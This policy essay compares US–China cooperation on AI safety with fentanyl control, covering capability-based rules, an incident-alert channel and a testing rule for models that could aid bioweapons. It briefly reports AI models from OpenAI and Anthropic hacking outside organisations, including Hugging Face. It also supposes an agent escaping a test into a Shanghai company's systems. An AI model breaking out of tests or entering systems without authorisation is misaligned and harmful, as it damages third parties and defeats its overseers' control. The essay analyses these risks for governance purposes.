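In 2019, China dealt with new fentanyl variants through a law that defined the whole class of drugs by chemical structure. Governments could similarly define dangerous AI models by what they can do in a test, instead of naming them. This would be less precise, because a police laboratory can work out a molecule's structure, whereas a model's score depends partly on how skilfully the testers question it. Someone can also retrain an open-weight model after it has passed. A rule based on tested abilities would therefore have more gaps than China's law, though it would be harder to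 evade than a list of named models.

### Loss of control may frighten both governments

The comparison with fentanyl is weakest for dangers that threaten both countries. The Center for American Progress argues that the Chinese Communist Party wants above all to stay in power, so it should fear an AI system that caused nationwide chaos. Qi Haotian, a Chinese contributor to the collection that includes Chan's essay, says that preventing AI misuse by criminals and terrorists is not a concession to a rival. If Chinese leaders agree, they have a reason to act even when Washington offers nothing in return.

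This is a good reason to expect cooperation on loss of control to be more stable than cooperation on precursors. But it depends on what leaders believe, and neither government has yet imposed binding rules against loss of control that match its more worried statements. It also does not apply to every AI risk, since Beijing has less reason to fear cyberattacks on American companies.

Agreements on AI also face an obstacle that cooperation on fentanyl did not. Both governments fear that slowing their AI companies would let the other win the contest between them. Chinese leaders had no reason to think that policing chemical brokers would let the United States win. The two governments could therefore agree about the danger of AI and still do less about it than China did about precursors.

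### The argument from a small number of developers

China has a vast number of chemical sellers, but only a few companies in the world can build the most advanced AI. *The Window Before the Workarounds* (China Focus, 2026), undergraduate Charlie Andrade's runner-up entry in an essay contest run by a University of California San Diego website, bases its argument for cooperation on the small number of AI companies. The essay never mentions fentanyl and instead compares AI with the attempt to use tariffs and export controls to move American firms out of China.

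Andrade takes three conditions for successful economic pressure from the political scientist William Norris. The country applying the pressure must depend less on the trade than its target does, the target must be unable to buy the goods elsewhere, and the concession demanded must be small enough for the target to accept. Andrade argues that American policy met none of them. Between 2017 and 2024, China's share of direct US imports fell by eight percentage points, but total imports kept rising as companies bought from Vietnam, Mexico and Taiwan instead.

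He thinks AI differs from fentanyl because about two dozen organisations, most of them close to their governments, do the most advanced work, and because both countries would suffer from a catastrophe. He proposes that developers test models before release to check that they do not improve themselves without human approval, help design weapons of mass destruction, or carry out autonomous cyberattacks. Engineers from both countries would agree on the measurements, and he says that "no firm can transship its way around the specification".

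A small number of developers would make inspection easier. China's controls on fentanyl medicines work much better than its controls on precursors, partly because only five companies may make the medicines. But Andrade's claim about evasion is too strong, because a user can avoid a restricted model by finding an open one. Andrade himself warns that open-weight models are shortening the time available to set effective rules.

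A government must also be willing to regulate companies, however few there are. Chinese police found and arrested the Hubei Aoks executives once Beijing wanted cooperation to succeed. The fentanyl sellers who lost business in 2019 were small brokers and families with little influence. Large AI companies may be easier to find than chemical brokers, but they may be much harder to restrain because they matter to both governments' economic and military plans.

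### When Beijing is the one asking

American companies build many of the most advanced AI models, and their models have caused some of the most alarming incidents. In July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their internal models had hacked outside organisations. One of OpenAI's victims was Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The Center for American Progress suggests that Beijing may fear a rushed American release more than anything its own developers might do. On loss of control, China could therefore be in the position the United States was in on fentanyl, worried about a danger that comes from the other country.

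This reverses the roles, but the comparison still has some use. Washington might delay, deny that it has a problem or ask for something in return, much as Beijing did. In a small precedent from the drug talks, Washington took more than three years to meet China's request for permanent control of all fentanyl-related substances, although American officials wanted it too.

Washington may be even slower to restrain its AI companies, because Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent regards America's lead as the reason Beijing is willing to talk. Domino Theory reported that he told CNBC the talks would not be the same if China had such a lead. If he is right that China is talking because it is behind, the United States may have less reason to discuss limits while it is ahead.

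### McGuire and his critics at Brookings

McGuire led US–China AI policy on Biden's National Security Council. He thinks an effective AI safety agreement is "unattainable" as long as China believes it can catch up and does not fear American reprisals for breaking its promises. He also points out that the United States and the Soviet Union signed their first agreements on crisis communication and nuclear testing only after the Cuban Missile Crisis had frightened their leaders. Chinese leaders have had no comparable experience.

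He sees three ways to change Beijing's position. Washington could loosen its chip controls and hope for good behaviour, wait for an AI disaster, or put China under "maximum pressure" by tightening the controls. He recommends maximum pressure, which he believes could widen the American lead from eight months to 18 or 24. Beijing would then fear American AI enough to negotiate for even modest limits on it. Meanwhile, he would hold a narrow safety dialogue that excluded export controls.

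MacCarthy and Schonander object that McGuire treats the dialogue as an arms control negotiation. They quote McGuire's references to agreements that would constrain Chinese AI development and place "modest constraints" on American AI. They want regular meetings between technical experts to exchange methods for testing models and reducing risks, with neither side giving anything up in return for the other's actions. The talks they propose would exclude chip controls, Chinese access to American models and any pressure on China to abandon open models.

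Their summary makes McGuire sound more optimistic about a deal than he is. He mentions constraints on China when describing agreements that he expects Beijing to reject for now. In the near term, he and his critics both want a narrow dialogue separate from export controls. They disagree about whether that dialogue should eventually lead to negotiated limits and whether weakening China's AI industry would help.

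Neither proposal fits the fentanyl record very well. American pressure on China worked best when Washington was willing to ease it in return for a specific step by Beijing. McGuire would not trade away the chip controls, so Beijing's reward for cooperating would be limits on American AI. Washington would have to restrain its own companies just when their lead was greatest, which seems unlikely under Trump.

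MacCarthy and Schonander's approach resembles the exchanges that followed the Woodside deal, and outsiders could hardly judge the results of those exchanges. Liu told Congress in June 2026 that neither Biden's diplomacy nor Trump's tariffs had yet produced results that were fully measurable, durable and adaptive. Exchanging testing methods could still help with dangers that both governments already want to reduce, but it would probably achieve little where China sees no danger to itself.

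Kimmel surveyed thirteen experts on which topics US–China talks on AI might make progress on. Seven were former US officials who had taken part in government talks with China, and six had worked in unofficial talks on AI safety. The former officials gave only two of twelve topics better than even odds of meaningful progress: nuclear risk, and using new AI models to fix flaws in open-source software. The experts from unofficial talks were more hopeful about almost everything. When Kimmel combined the ratings for feasibility and importance, preventing AI from helping people make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons was among the leading topics. The sample is tiny and came largely from his own contacts.

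### Example: an incident channel

By mid-November 2026, no public statement had explained who would staff the new AI incident channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

Suppose that an American developer's AI agent escapes from a test and enters the computers of a company in Shanghai. A useful warning would require several things to happen:

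1. The developer notices the escape and works out where the agent went.
2. It tells the US government.
3. American officials decide to alert China.
4. Someone in Beijing receives the alert and contacts the company.
5. The company checks its systems and reports back.

The channel is most likely to fail at the decision to send the alert. A warning would help the Chinese company but embarrass the American one, and might give Beijing clues about what an unreleased model can do. As with an American tip about a Chinese chemical seller, one country would bear most of the burden and the other would get most of the benefit. This imbalance would shrink over time if both countries had incidents to report, but Washington would probably have more at first, given what American companies disclosed in 2026.

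Andrade thinks such a channel would need only one empowered official on each side, and that shared vulnerability would make it "self-enforcing". The drug record suggests otherwise, because China stopped reporting suspicious chemical shipments for about three years even though the international system for reporting them still worked.

The two governments could make it harder to stay silent about an AI incident by agreeing in advance on what must be reported and how quickly. For example, they could promise to alert each other within 48 hours whenever an AI system gained unauthorised access to a computer in the other country. Break-ins often leave traces, so the victim's government would sometimes discover one that the other had failed to report. A vaguer criterion, such as a "serious" loss of control, would let officials argue that nothing reportable had happened.

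The two countries could also exchange test messages on fixed dates, so that an unanswered one would reveal a problem before an emergency. The operators should be technical staff whose work continues when trade talks break down. The Center for American Progress suggests beginning with an American briefing on the Hugging Face attack, at which Chinese officials could ask questions. That would somewhat embarrass Washington, but the incident is already public.

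The channel could also help with false accusations. Chan gives the example of an attack on one country made to look as if it came from the other. A quick denial would not settle the matter, but it would be more believable if it came with technical evidence and the two sides had a history of accurate alerts.

### Example: a rule on models that could help make biological weapons

A shared rule against releasing models that could help make biological weapons has better prospects than most AI agreements, because an engineered disease could spread through both countries. Each government could require developers to test a model before release and, if it gave a novice significant help in making such a weapon, to add safeguards or withhold it.

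The governments would have to agree on how to test without teaching each other anything dangerous. The article reposted by QOSHE suggests sharing the test procedures but keeping the contents secret. In one kind of test, people with different levels of expertise carry out harmless laboratory tasks that stand in for dangerous ones, and researchers measure whether those using AI do better than those using only published literature. Without exchanging weapons knowledge, American and Chinese officials could agree on the number of participants, the laboratory's security and what result counts as a failure.

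Even if both countries benefited equally from the rule, it would burden them differently. An American developer that runs its model on its own computers can add a filter and continue selling access. A filter is much less effective on an open-weight model, because users can alter the model without the developer's knowledge. MacCarthy and Schonander note that almost all Chinese models are open and warn that Beijing would see pressure to restrict them as an attempt to hold back its companies. So China may want something in return for accepting the rule, even though it shares the danger.

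Equal treatment would be the most suitable thing for the United States to offer in return. It could apply the same test to its own closed models, publish the rule and let outside auditors check that companies followed it. This would meet much of the demand made on Chinese state television and would also reduce the risk from American models. Unlike supplying chips, it would not help China build more powerful systems.

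Verification would be easy after an open release but hard before one. American researchers could download a Chinese model and find that it failed the test, but terrorists could download it too, and nobody could recall the copies. Each government would therefore need evidence, before release, that the other was enforcing the test, such as the number of models it had tested, delayed and refused. If every model in one country passed for several years while abilities improved quickly, the other government would have good reason to suspect that the tests were too easy.

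The rule would also have to cover altered versions of existing models and developers in other countries. Zheng Lefeng, another Chinese contributor to the Brookings collection, argues that US–China cooperation is necessary but insufficient because attackers can turn to the least regulated system anywhere. Traffickers can buy precursors from India, which supports his point. Michael O'Hanlon of Brookings recommends screening people who want to use advanced equipment for making genetic material. This would add a second check when an attacker needs physical equipment, whichever model he had used.
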